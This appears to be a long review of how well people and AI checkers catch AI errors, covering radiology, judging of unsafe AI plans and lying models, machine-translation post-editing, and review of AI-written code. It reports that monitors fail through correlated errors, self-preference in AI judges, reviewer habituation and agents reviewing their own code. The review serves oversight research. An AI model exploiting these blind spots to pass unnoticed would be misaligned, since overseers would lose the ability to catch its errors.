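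To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model in which a radiologist adds their own evidence to the AI's in log-odds. An ideal reader would discount any overlap between the two and then give each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88 and the AI's a weight of 0.26, and the model fitted best when it assumed they did not discount the overlap.

Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, and a radiologist who thinks it 20 percent likely learns that the AI puts it at 40 percent. Treated as independent evidence, the AI's figure multiplies the odds by six, and a radiologist with the estimated weights would move to about 32 percent. But the AI may be responding to the same faint shadow that the radiologist has already considered. If it usually gives 60 percent to scans that look like this to a radiologist, then 40 percent is lower than expected, and the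 radiologist's estimate should fall. For 22.5 percent of the assessments in the experiment, treating the AI as independent would move the estimate in the wrong direction.

If the radiologist in the example gave both opinions full weight and still ignored the overlap, the estimate would rise to 60 percent. Underweighting the AI therefore reduces the error from counting the same evidence twice. Training radiologists to trust the AI more could make them less accurate unless the training also taught them about the overlap.

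Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as giving the AI more weight than one's own information. These radiologists gave it less, much like Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who overruled an AI that was better than they were. This finding and the eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, in which readers found far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed, can both be true. A person can rely on an AI too little on average and still be pulled towards it when it is wrong, and any movement towards a wrong answer does harm.

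Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given these habits, most X-rays should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its answer. But the medical conditions in the experiment weren't rare, and the radiologists recommended treatment or follow-up in 31 percent of their judgements. An AI that is almost always right, and whose confidence is accurate, would seldom give the uncertain estimates that did the harm.

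### How often people and models fail together

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online, on 3,957 questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Committees of three people, working without AI, were right 62.5 percent of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13 percent of the questions, but both were wrong on 22 percent. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, the committees were right only 36.7 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent overall.

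A model's errors still overlapped less with people's errors than with another model's. The correlation was 0.41 between the committees and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

People who had an AI's help were more often wrong on the questions it got wrong. Committees that chose from three candidate answers by Sonnet were right on only 20.6 percent of the questions Sonnet got wrong. Other committees had help from Gemini, which split each question into parts and filled in answers it was confident of. They were right on 21.8 percent of the questions Gemini got wrong, compared with 36.2 percent for committees without help. Both groups did better than those without help on the questions the model got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so the help may not have caused all of the drop. But people's choices were consistent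 with the help misleading them. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, people picked the right one only 11 percent of the time on one set of questions and 16 percent on another.

Shi and colleagues also tested software that chose between the person's answer and the model's. Across 260 configurations, even the best rule for each did 0.3 percentage points worse on average than the better of the two alone. People could correct many of the AI's errors, but the software could not identify when to use their answers.

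The overlap between people's and AI's mistakes varies greatly by task. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models judged 999 images in a test of detecting synthetic legal evidence. Whether an answer was correct correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 between models, but at only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any model. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that people and the AI almost never failed on the same items in one test of spotting technical threats. In forecasting, by contrast, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people's and models' errors were positively correlated. Prompting models to reason differently from people, or to anticipate people's mistakes, made the correlation negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

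### A second AI as the checker

If a clerk catches too few errors, the insurer could have another AI do the checking. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how often models make the same mistakes, using a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company, architecture and size. When one model graded another, it accepted wrong answers that it would have chosen itself.

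Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a different measure. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond what their accuracy predicts, and it treats two different wrong answers as disagreement. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One judge marked a small model from its own family as 71 percent correct and a model from another family as 67 percent, although the second model scored ten percentage points higher on the multiple-choice version of the test.

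Larger panels don't solve the problem. Kohli had nine models from seven families classify the logical relation between pairs of sentences. A panel of n judges with an average correlation of ρ is equivalent to roughly n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 judges of product data were equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. That panel outperformed every one of its members, while Kohli's did no better than its best member.

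Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested stronger models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with only 0.07 between leading models and weaker ones with downloadable weights. These averages can be put into the formula to calculate how another leading model or a weaker one would perform when checking 1,000 choices by a leading model, 80 of them wrong.

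| Checker | Checker's own accuracy | Errors caught, of 80 | Correct choices wrongly challenged, of 920 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good model with independent errors | 92% | 74 | 74 |
| Another leading model | 92% | 32 | 32 |
| Weaker model | 66% | 44 | 304 |

The leading model catches 40 percent of the errors, less than half of what its accuracy suggests. The weaker model catches more, but raises so many false alarms that it would help only where a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm. A person reviewing what either model had passed would find errors rarer and would know that two AIs had agreed on each item.

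These correlations may be too high, because mistakes in the answer key look like errors that every good model shares. Suppose two models are each right 95 percent of the time and fail independently, but 3 percent of the key is wrong. Each would appear to be 92 percent accurate, and their errors would appear to correlate at 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that introducing errors into up to 10 percent of the key barely changed the correlation among their weaker judges. But key mistakes make up a larger share of a model's apparent errors as it improves, so this test is less reassuring about the leading models. The growing share could also account for part of the trend that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found.

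### The case that people and AI fail separately

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an imperfect AI can still make laboratories much safer, because its errors are largely unrelated to lapses of human attention. A language model doesn't tire on a night shift or stop noticing a hazard that has been there for months. If a researcher detects 80 percent of hazards and an AI detects 70 percent, Radpour calculates, the two together would miss only 6 percent.

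That 6 percent is 20 percent times 30 percent, so the calculation assumes independence and can't be evidence for it. Radpour also cites a clinical study in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 percent, but people and AI whose errors partly overlapped could have produced the same gain. At the correlation that Shi and colleagues measured, the researcher and the AI would both miss about 13.5 percent of hazards. The AI would still prevent about a third of the researcher's misses if the researcher heeded its warnings, so Radpour's practical advice could be right even if their errors aren't independent.

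*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) gives better evidence for independence. It compares the judgments of a pair of specially trained models with the majority vote of 48 experts on the same 89 research pitches. The models were wrong on 33 and the experts on 52. Both were wrong on 20, close to the 19 expected if their errors were independent. With only 89 pitches, the true correlation between their errors could still be as high as about 0.2. The experts were right on only 13 of the 33 pitches that the models got wrong, so having independent errors doesn't make someone a good checker if they are often wrong.

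Radpour's claim is more plausible for lapses than for hard cases. Someone who skips half the items at random misses about half of the AI's errors, whatever they are, so the skipping doesn't make human and AI errors more correlated. An AI that audits a tired researcher's work can catch many of the mistakes caused by lapses. The insurer's clerk instead checks the AI's work and sees its entry first. If a plausible entry makes the clerk less likely to open the letter, the clerk will lapse most often on the AI's most plausible mistakes.

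## Professional translators checking machine translation

Professional translators now spend much of their time correcting machine translations. When a translation reads well, they are tempted not to check it against the original.

In post-editing, a translator sees the source text beside the machine's version and corrects whatever is wrong. In light post-editing, the translator fixes only what would mislead or confuse a reader and leaves clumsy phrasing alone. Full post-editing should produce a text as good as one translated from scratch. For important texts, a second translator then compares the finished version with the source, a step called revision.

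The international standard for post-editing, ISO 18587, requires the same skills as the standard for ordinary translation, plus a basic understanding of the errors that machines make. Yamada (2019), in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, points out that this understanding is hard to acquire because each new kind of system makes different errors.

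### Errors that read well

An English medical abstract says "No significant differences were found with respect to principal diagnoses". A Dutch version reads "Er werden significante verschillen gevonden met betrekking tot de belangrijkste diagnoses", which leaves out *geen* ("no") and so means that significant differences were found. The Dutch sentence is grammatical and sounds like any other medical abstract. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted this error in a test of professional post-editors, and three of the six who worked without any aid left it in.

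The statistical system that Google used until 2016 left words untranslated, broke the grammar and chose wrong particles, and a reader could notice these errors without looking at the source. The neural systems that replaced it still get meanings wrong, but clumsy phrasing signals the error much less often. A post-editor who reads mainly the translation will therefore have a lower d′ with a neural system, even if errors are just as common.

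Automatic checkers also miss errors in fluent text. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026, *In the Blind*) used automatic quality scores to pick the best of up to 26 machine translations for each of 3,277 documents. About 145 of the chosen translations were in the wrong language, mostly fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian.

### The same text, three years apart

Yamada had students correct Google's Japanese translations of a 486-word Wikipedia passage about Steve Jobs, first in 2014 with output from its statistical system and later with output from its neural one. All the errors came from the translation systems. The students were studying English and had only a little training in post-editing.

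| | Statistical system | Neural system |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 43 | 28 |
| Major errors in the machine's version | 31 | 10 |
| Major errors left by the average student | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Share of major errors corrected | 78% | 68% |

The catch rate fell by ten percentage points, while the number of remaining errors fell by more than half. Rarity probably did not cause the drop in the catch rate, although the pattern resembles the argument from rarity. Ten major errors in 26 short segments is still a lot, and the ideal checker catches nearly all errors when they are that common. Yamada also concludes that the difference in correction rates was not statistically significant.

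A better explanation is that the neural system had fixed the easier errors. The two segments that gave students the most trouble were the same in both years. In one, Gil Amelio, then the head of Apple, "turned to NeXT Computer", meaning that Apple looked to NeXT for an operating system. In the neural version, Amelio moves to NeXT, as if changing jobs. The sentence sounds natural in Japanese, and students edited it less than average. It accounted for 38 percent of all the errors they left.

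Yamada also compared the machine's errors with those the students made when they translated from scratch. The neural system's errors followed nearly the same pattern as the students', with distorted meaning the most common error for both, whereas the statistical system made many errors of other kinds. The students checking the neural system were therefore looking for mostly the same kinds of errors they made themselves, which would raise the error correlation.

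Yamada cites a 2017 study by Comparin and Mendes in which post-editors corrected 85 percent of the errors in English–Italian machine translations, and treats that figure as the professional standard. The post-editors still missed relatively many errors of meaning.

### Thirteen planted errors

The QE4PE study is a more demanding test of professionals. Twenty-four freelance translators, 12 working into Italian and 12 into Dutch, corrected biomedical abstracts and social media posts translated by NLLB, an open system from Meta. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors in each language, in roughly one segment in 30. These included reversed verbs, wrong acronyms and swapped numbers.

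Six translators saw plain text, and the other 18 saw highlights on words likely to be wrong. Each of these 18 saw one of three kinds of highlights, with six translators per kind. The first kind marked words that at least two of three earlier post-editors had changed, the second came from a model trained on human error annotations, and the third came from the translation system's own uncertainty. The table combines all three kinds.

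| Planted error | Corrected without highlights | Corrected with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Negation removed | 50% | 39% |
| Verb reversed | 67% | 78% |
| Wrong number | 67% | 83% |
| Two numbers swapped | 17% | 50% |
| Wrong acronym (four errors) | 4% | 38% |
| All 13 errors | 44% | 61% |

Without highlights, experienced professionals corrected fewer than half of the errors. They did better with highlights, and it hardly mattered whether people or software had chosen the words to highlight. More than half of the improvement came from the four acronyms. The missing *geen* was no easier to catch with highlights, perhaps because a highlight can mark only words that are there. Each group had six people, so some of the differences between groups may reflect who was in them.

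These figures also give a rough idea of how much a second translator's revision would help. The six translators who worked without highlights tended to miss the same errors, and none of them corrected any of three wrong acronyms in one document. If their results were combined in pairs, the second translator would catch only about 30 percent of the errors the first had missed, compared with 44 percent if equally good translators missed errors independently. Real revisers might do better or worse, since they read a text that somebody has already corrected.

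The results for highlights are different when measured by the machine's errors. Other translators annotated 148 segments in each language before and after post-editing. The table shows the total major errors they found across the two languages, averaged over the three translators in each group.

| | Major mistranslations | Other major errors |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's version | 46 | 48 |
| Post-edited, no highlights | 28 | 15 |
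| Post-edited, highlights based on human edits | 27 | 11 |
| Post-edited, highlights from the trained model | 33 | 25 |
| Post-edited, highlights from the system's uncertainty | 36 | 24 |

Without highlights, post-editing removed about 40 percent of the major mistranslations and nearly 70 percent of the other major errors, such as bad grammar and unreadable sentences. This is what one would expect if translators mainly notice what sounds wrong.

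Translators with automatic highlights left more major errors than those without, although they corrected more of the planted ones. The highlights may have drawn their attention away from the rest of the text, as the red boxes seem to have done for people searching mammograms. But in Dutch, translators with uncertainty highlights left the fewest major errors, so chance differences between groups of three are at least as likely an explanation. Either way, the number of planted errors a post-editor corrects may be a poor guide to how many real ones they leave in.

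Highlights did not make translators consistently faster. Sarti and colleagues found that two-thirds of translators worked more slowly with highlights than without them on biomedical texts, some taking twice as long, but the same share worked faster with them on social media posts. With highlights, translators changed more of the text in Italian (12 to 16 percent, compared with 5 percent without) and less in Dutch. Most translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and one called them "more of an eye distraction".

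An AI can also overreact to such hints. When Kanojia and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 the quality scores and had it correct their chosen translations, it rewrote 99.5 percent of the documents and lost some correct details. Also marking suspicious words made this slightly worse.

### How often current systems are wrong

Every year, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has people score new systems on fresh texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human translations were among the winners for only six of 15 language pairs, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won in 14. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) re-examined part of the previous year's data with a finer method and found that machines had overtaken the human translation in accuracy. *REBEAL* (2026) also argues that human translations are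 no longer the best available.

People came out ahead again in 2026, with translations they wrote from scratch ranking first among 44 systems in Kanojia and colleagues' recalculation of that year's scores from human annotators. Machine translations that people had corrected ranked eighth, behind six machine systems, when every segment counted equally, and second when every document counted equally. The rankings are rough because annotators did not score every system on the same texts.

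Annotators also marked each error as minor or major. Kanojia and colleagues give the averages for the two kinds of human translation and for their own set of machine translations, which they picked from seven models.

| | All errors per segment | Major errors per segment |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation from scratch | 1.22 | 0.30 |
| Human post-editing | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Selected machine translations | 1.58 | 0.55 |

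If major errors fell at random, 42 percent of the machine-translated segments would contain at least one, but the real share is lower because errors tend to cluster in difficult passages. Annotators scored 15 percent of these segments below 50 out of 100, compared with 11 percent of the post-edited ones. The set included many translations by weaker models, so the best systems do better.

The post-edited texts had fewer errors overall than those translated from scratch but slightly more major ones. The translators may have polished the machine's sentences and overlooked some of its errors in meaning, though the difference is small and the texts were not all the same.

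WMT picks demanding material, including transcripts of speech, on which the machine translations scored worst. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, covers 5,000 samples of real-world text from ten fields, with AI judges marking the translation errors. The judges found a mistranslation in 31.8 percent of the translations by Tencent's new model and an omission or addition in 5.5 percent. Only 2.2 percent scored below 60 out of 100, compared with 7.4 percent for the previous version. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored about one point higher on average, so their error rates are probably similar or a little lower.

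At those rates, a translator who post-edits 250 such samples a day would come across about 80 with some mistranslation and five or six that are badly wrong. Even the serious errors are at least 20 times as frequent as the errors of an AI that is right 99.9 percent of the time.

Only narrow kinds of machine translation error have become very rare. When people evaluated *Hy-MT3* on video game text, they found a wrong game term in 0.08 percent of samples and a damaged placeholder in another 0.08 percent. A placeholder is code that the game replaces with something like a player's name. Software can find damaged placeholders, so translators don't need to read for some of these rarest errors.

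### Whether translators miss more when errors are rarer

No published study appears to have measured how professional translators' catch rate changes as the same kinds of error become rarer. Yamada's comparison comes nearest, but its errors differed in kind as well as number. The QE4PE study shows that professionals can miss more than half of the critical errors when about one segment in 30 contains one. But its translators were also correcting many ordinary errors, so they had no reason to think the text was nearly perfect. Post-editors working with a much better system would have reason to think so, and might miss more.

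Studies of the errors post-editors leave don't settle the question either. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) ranks the most frequent errors in specialised texts before and after correction. The most frequent errors translators left were complex noun phrases, wrong terms and distorted meanings, which were also among the most frequent in the raw output of two of the three machine systems. The ranking doesn't show what share of these errors the translators corrected. Omissions ranked third among the errors left by a second group, experts in language technology, but were not in the top ten for any of the machines, so the experts may have introduced some of them.

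Natural errors are a poor basis for measuring a catch rate, because people disagree about what counts as one. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the errors marked in different rounds of human annotation overlapped by at most 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement. A translator who leaves a phrase that an annotator objects to may have missed an error or judged the phrase acceptable. Disputed errors make up a larger share of the remaining errors as machines improve, so the measured catch rate could fall even if translators were as careful as ever.

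Experimenters could avoid disagreements about what counts as an error by planting clear ones, such as a missing "no". They could plant the same errors in one segment in 10 for some translators and one in 1,000 for others, using texts that professionals had already corrected. At the rarer rate, a reasonably precise estimate of the share of errors caught would require 96,000 segments, which would take one translator 384 working days at 250 a day. An agency that already employs hundreds of post-editors could collect that much data in a week or two, but it would have to be willing to plant errors in its customers' texts and certain of removing every one before delivery.

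## Developers reviewing AI-written code

In code review, a developer reads a change that someone else has made to a program, comments on it, and approves it or asks for corrections. The proposed change, or pull request, normally needs this approval before it is added to the project.

AI-written code is hard to review because there is so much of it and because its remaining mistakes are often hard to see. A coding agent usually runs tests and repairs whatever fails before anyone looks at the result. In a project written entirely by Anthropic's Claude, *Between the Commits* (2026) found that the model got the code itself wrong in four of about 105 bouts of writing and fixed all four before committing its work. Reviewers don't see errors fixed this way, only the defects that pass the tests, which are hard to notice for the same reason as mistranslations that read well.

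### More changes than reviewers can read

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer in June 2025. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

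| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Only a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, and this should happen more often if the code improves. But reviewers with twice the load and little more time had to read less of each change or read it faster.

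Other companies and projects report the same pressure. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change at Meta doubled in length within a year and each developer submitted 51 percent more changes, so each developer produced about three times as much code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that by June 2026, in public projects run by AI developers, people wrote 36 percent as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as in early 2024. Comments on other changes had also fallen, to 46 percent of the earlier rate, so reviewers seem to have less time for everything. Some of those other changes were probably AI-written too, since the method detects only part of AI use.

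### Approving more and commenting less

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, asked whether individual reviewers change as they see more AI-written code. They studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents on GitHub between January and July 2025, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
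| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The median reviewer wrote 17 reviews, so a tenth of that is one or two. Comparing the first half of each person's reviews with the second half gives a steadier estimate and a smaller rise, from 30.1 to 36.8 percent.

Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 38 percent in January to 29 percent in June, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient towards everyone. The agents' changes had not become smaller either. A reviewer's own experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which counts somewhat against the idea that the agents were improving. It doesn't rule this out, because people may learn over months which jobs to give an agent, and its changes would then get better as their experience grew.

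Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, meaning that reviewers inspected less after many good experiences. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers who had only come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as deeply. But the number of comments doesn't measure depth of inspection. Reviewers comment mostly when they find something to object to, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments.

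Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. As with Claude Code's permission prompts, the approval rate alone can't show whether reviewers became less careful. Even in the last tenth of their reviews, the developers approved fewer than half of the changes, which doesn't look like rubber-stamping.

The reviewers' median response time also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Changes probably spent most of that time waiting in a queue. If so, the slowdown fits overload better than complacency. Overloaded reviewers need fewer changes to read, whereas warnings about over-trust might help complacent ones.

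Using a second set of GitHub data, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of merged agent-written changes that no person had reviewed fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026, the same share as for human-written changes. They present this as the opposite of Yu's finding, but both could be true if more changes were reviewed and each review became more lenient. They also found that 40 percent of agent-written changes had been examined only by the developer who set the agent to work, compared with 21.5 percent of human-written ones. Whether agent-written code gets more or less independent review than human-written code therefore depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

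*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review on 61 percent of agent-written pull requests and no visible human participation on 84 percent, though people may have read some of them without leaving a comment.

When people do start a discussion, they seem to put more into AI-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 conversations about specific pieces of code in 300 projects, and reports that human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds of discussion when an agent had written the code. This is evidence against a general loss of interest, but the data include only code that somebody commented on, so a reviewer who approves ten changes in silence and argues at length about the eleventh would raise the average. The extra rounds may also be instructions to the agent, which can answer at once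 and try again.

### Defects that pass the tests

Unlike these records, the experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* shows which changes were faulty, because the researchers planted the faults. Thirty-six people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, each did six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it was wrong and failed the automatic checks, with a comment that explained the problem. In the remaining two it had what the researchers call a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

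In one task, the code had to calculate what a member owed from a list of charges and refunds, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal the error. To find it, a reviewer had to test a charge with an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero, or spot the mistake in the code.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. They relied on the automatic checks alone only six times, so neglect explains few of the misses.

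| What participants did with the 71 silent defects | Number |
|---|---|
| Made some check of their own | 65 |
| Checked something related to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more in other ways. The largest losses came at the second step, where people asked the agent to "check" its work or reran an example without thinking about what could be wrong. An interface that displays the agent's steps, or a machine-checked proof, might give these people evidence they didn't know to look for.

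Participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of the 43 misses (79 percent), so asking reviewers how sure they are would reveal little about whether they had missed a defect. Time was a better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they missed. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

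Rarity can't explain these misses. Four of the six tasks were defective, and of the four whose code passed the checks, two were wrong. At that rate, an ideal checker would suspect nearly everything. The participants missed most of the silent defects because they couldn't easily tell them from correct code (low discriminability). If defects were rare, a stricter criterion for reporting them and less careful reading would presumably lower the 39 percent further.

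The order of the tasks may have affected how alert participants were. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The researchers suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful and that a single success can undo this. This is consistent with flight-simulator experiments in which people monitored automation poorly when it hardly ever failed.

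Only six people saw the second sequence, however, and their result is oddly low. Participants fixed 39 percent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, when nothing in that round had alerted them. If the six had only lost their alertness, they should have fixed about the same share, or four of the 11 defects, but they fixed one. They may have been weaker at the task. The difference between 12 of 24 and one of 11 is therefore weak evidence for an effect. The effect would matter a great deal in practice, because an agent that is right 99 percent of the time would almost always give its reviewer a success between two failures.

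### Reading code with an AI's review in hand

In many projects, an AI now comments on a code change before a person reads it. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how this affects experienced reviewers. They planted 48 problems in 12 short programs and had 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, write 72 reviews. A third of the reviews started from scratch, a third from a GPT-4 review, and a third from a review that listed every planted problem and that the developers believed an AI had written.

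Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more problems in total than developers working alone, but the extra ones were minor. Both groups found a median of 50 percent of the planted problems, which were more severe. GPT-4's reviews had already listed 42 percent of the planted problems on average. If the developers had kept these and found half of the rest, as they would have done alone, they would have ended with about 71 percent, but they found hardly any of the others.

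Part of the shortfall may come from error correlation, if the problems GPT-4 missed were also the hardest for people. But the developers who saw the AI's review also commented mostly on the same lines it had, while those working alone commented on a wider range of lines. The volunteers who missed tumours outside the red box on a mammogram behaved similarly. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has written their own.

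The developers who received the complete list kept nearly all of it, but they took as long as those who started without a list because they checked each comment against the code. So even a perfect AI reviewer might save little time if people still verify its work. To save that time, an employer would have to let them stop checking. GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, and a better AI review would leave less for the person to add.

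Developers in ordinary projects are more suspicious of review comments from AI than from people. In Zhong's data, they adopted 16.6 percent of the changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5 percent of those that people suggested. A rejected suggestion isn't necessarily wrong, but someone who turns down five out of six may start to skim them and miss one that would have prevented a failure.

### Letting an AI review instead

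Some companies want to go further and drop the human reviewer, so that AI both writes and reviews the code. Engineers call this a "lights-off" software factory. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI reviewers are good enough for this, using 1,000 past changes to open-source projects. Each change had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the changes were merged, and the rest were found afterwards. The AI reviewers were not told that the changes contained bugs.

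The best of them, running Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its first five comments in 71.9 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so in 47.7 percent. The table gives the Opus 5 results as numbers of bugs.

| | AI found it | AI missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers had caught it | 398 | 102 |
| Human reviewers had missed it | 321 | 179 |

The AI found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that people had missed, so it would clearly improve on human review alone. People also add to what the AI finds, and together they would have caught 82.1 percent of the bugs. But people had caught only 102 (36 percent) of the 281 bugs that the AI missed, compared with 50 percent of all the bugs. The correlation between their errors is about 0.17, lower than in most of the earlier comparisons of people with AI.

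The 50 percent comes from how Yang and colleagues chose the cases and doesn't measure how good human reviewers are. Yang's team did find about as many bugs caught before merging as after. But their collection can't include bugs that nobody ever found, some of which both the people and the AI would presumably have missed. Most of the original reviewers also worked without an AI's comments. If reviewers who start from the AI's list add as little as Tufano's did, people and AI together would catch fewer than 82 percent in practice.

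Every change in the test contained a bug, so the test also can't show how often an AI reviewer raises false alarms about good code. Opus 5 made about six comments on each change. If it made as many on changes with nothing wrong, developers would have to read many comments for each real bug when bugs were rare.

AI reviewers did up to 25.5 percent worse on 800 changes from two large private projects at one company. Fewer of the bugs in those changes were visible in the changed lines, and finding the others required knowledge of the rest of the system. A confident explanation can also mislead an AI, as it can a person. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because the programmer's comment and the description of the change both stated what the code was supposed to do.

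Yang and colleagues conclude that a project should skip human review only for narrow changes with minor consequences. Even this may be optimistic when the same model writes and reviews the code, because models from the same company tend to make the same mistakes. In 94 percent of the conversations in Zhong's data where an agent reviewed agent-written code, the agent was reviewing its own code.

Meta's RADAR system merges a code change without human review if a risk score puts it among the safest, an AI reviewer classifies it with high confidence as containing only harmless kinds of edit, and it passes automatic checks. By May 2026, RADAR had merged more than 331,000 changes. These changes caused a fiftieth as many production incidents (failures in the running service) as other changes, and developers undid them a third as often.

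These figures are weak evidence on whether human review is necessary, because Meta chose the changes for being safe. To illustrate its risk score, Adams and colleagues describe flagging the riskiest tenth of changes and thereby catching 60 percent of those that cause incidents. With such a score, a flagged change would be about 14 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, regardless of who reviewed it. Meta could test the effect of human review by sending a random half of similar low-risk changes to people and comparing the incident rates. If one such change in 1,000 caused an incident, showing that review halved the rate would take about 47,000 changes in each group, and RADAR handles more than 25,000 a day.

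Exempting safe changes from human review should also make defects more common in the changes people still read, but the effect is modest. Even if the safer half of all changes contained no defects, removing it would only double the share of faulty changes in the rest.

### Defects that reach users

If reviewers were letting more faulty code through, developers would probably have to revert (undo) more merged changes, but so far they don't seem to. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier ones fell slightly while human review became rarer and thinner. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the one or two weeks after merging an AI-written change.

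Two other comparisons had similar results. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that developers reverted 11.5 percent of human-written changes within 90 days of merging and 10.5 percent of the 267 written by Claude Code, a difference that was not significant. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.52 million changes made at Google over a year in which AI's share of new code whose origin Google could trace rose to nearly 70 percent. AI-written changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones, but developers reverted them less often once they had passed review.

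This is the best available evidence that reduced human review has not caused a sudden rise in failures. It doesn't show that the remaining human review is useless, because AI review expanded over the same period and may have caught problems that people no longer did. Developers may also have given AI the safer jobs. At He's company, the share of changes reverted fell slightly, but the volume of changes tripled, so the total number of reverts rose. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times while all changes per developer rose 1.8 times, but without records of what the fixes repaired, nobody can tell whether the bugs were old or new.

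Developers also revert only the faults they notice. Google's AI-written C++ used 5 to 8 percent more computing resources than human-written code, but that increase gives nobody a reason to undo any particular change. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, examined bug fixes written by agents and found that a successful merge did not reliably indicate good code. Most of the problems they found made the code harder to maintain. Bugs were less common but often severe.

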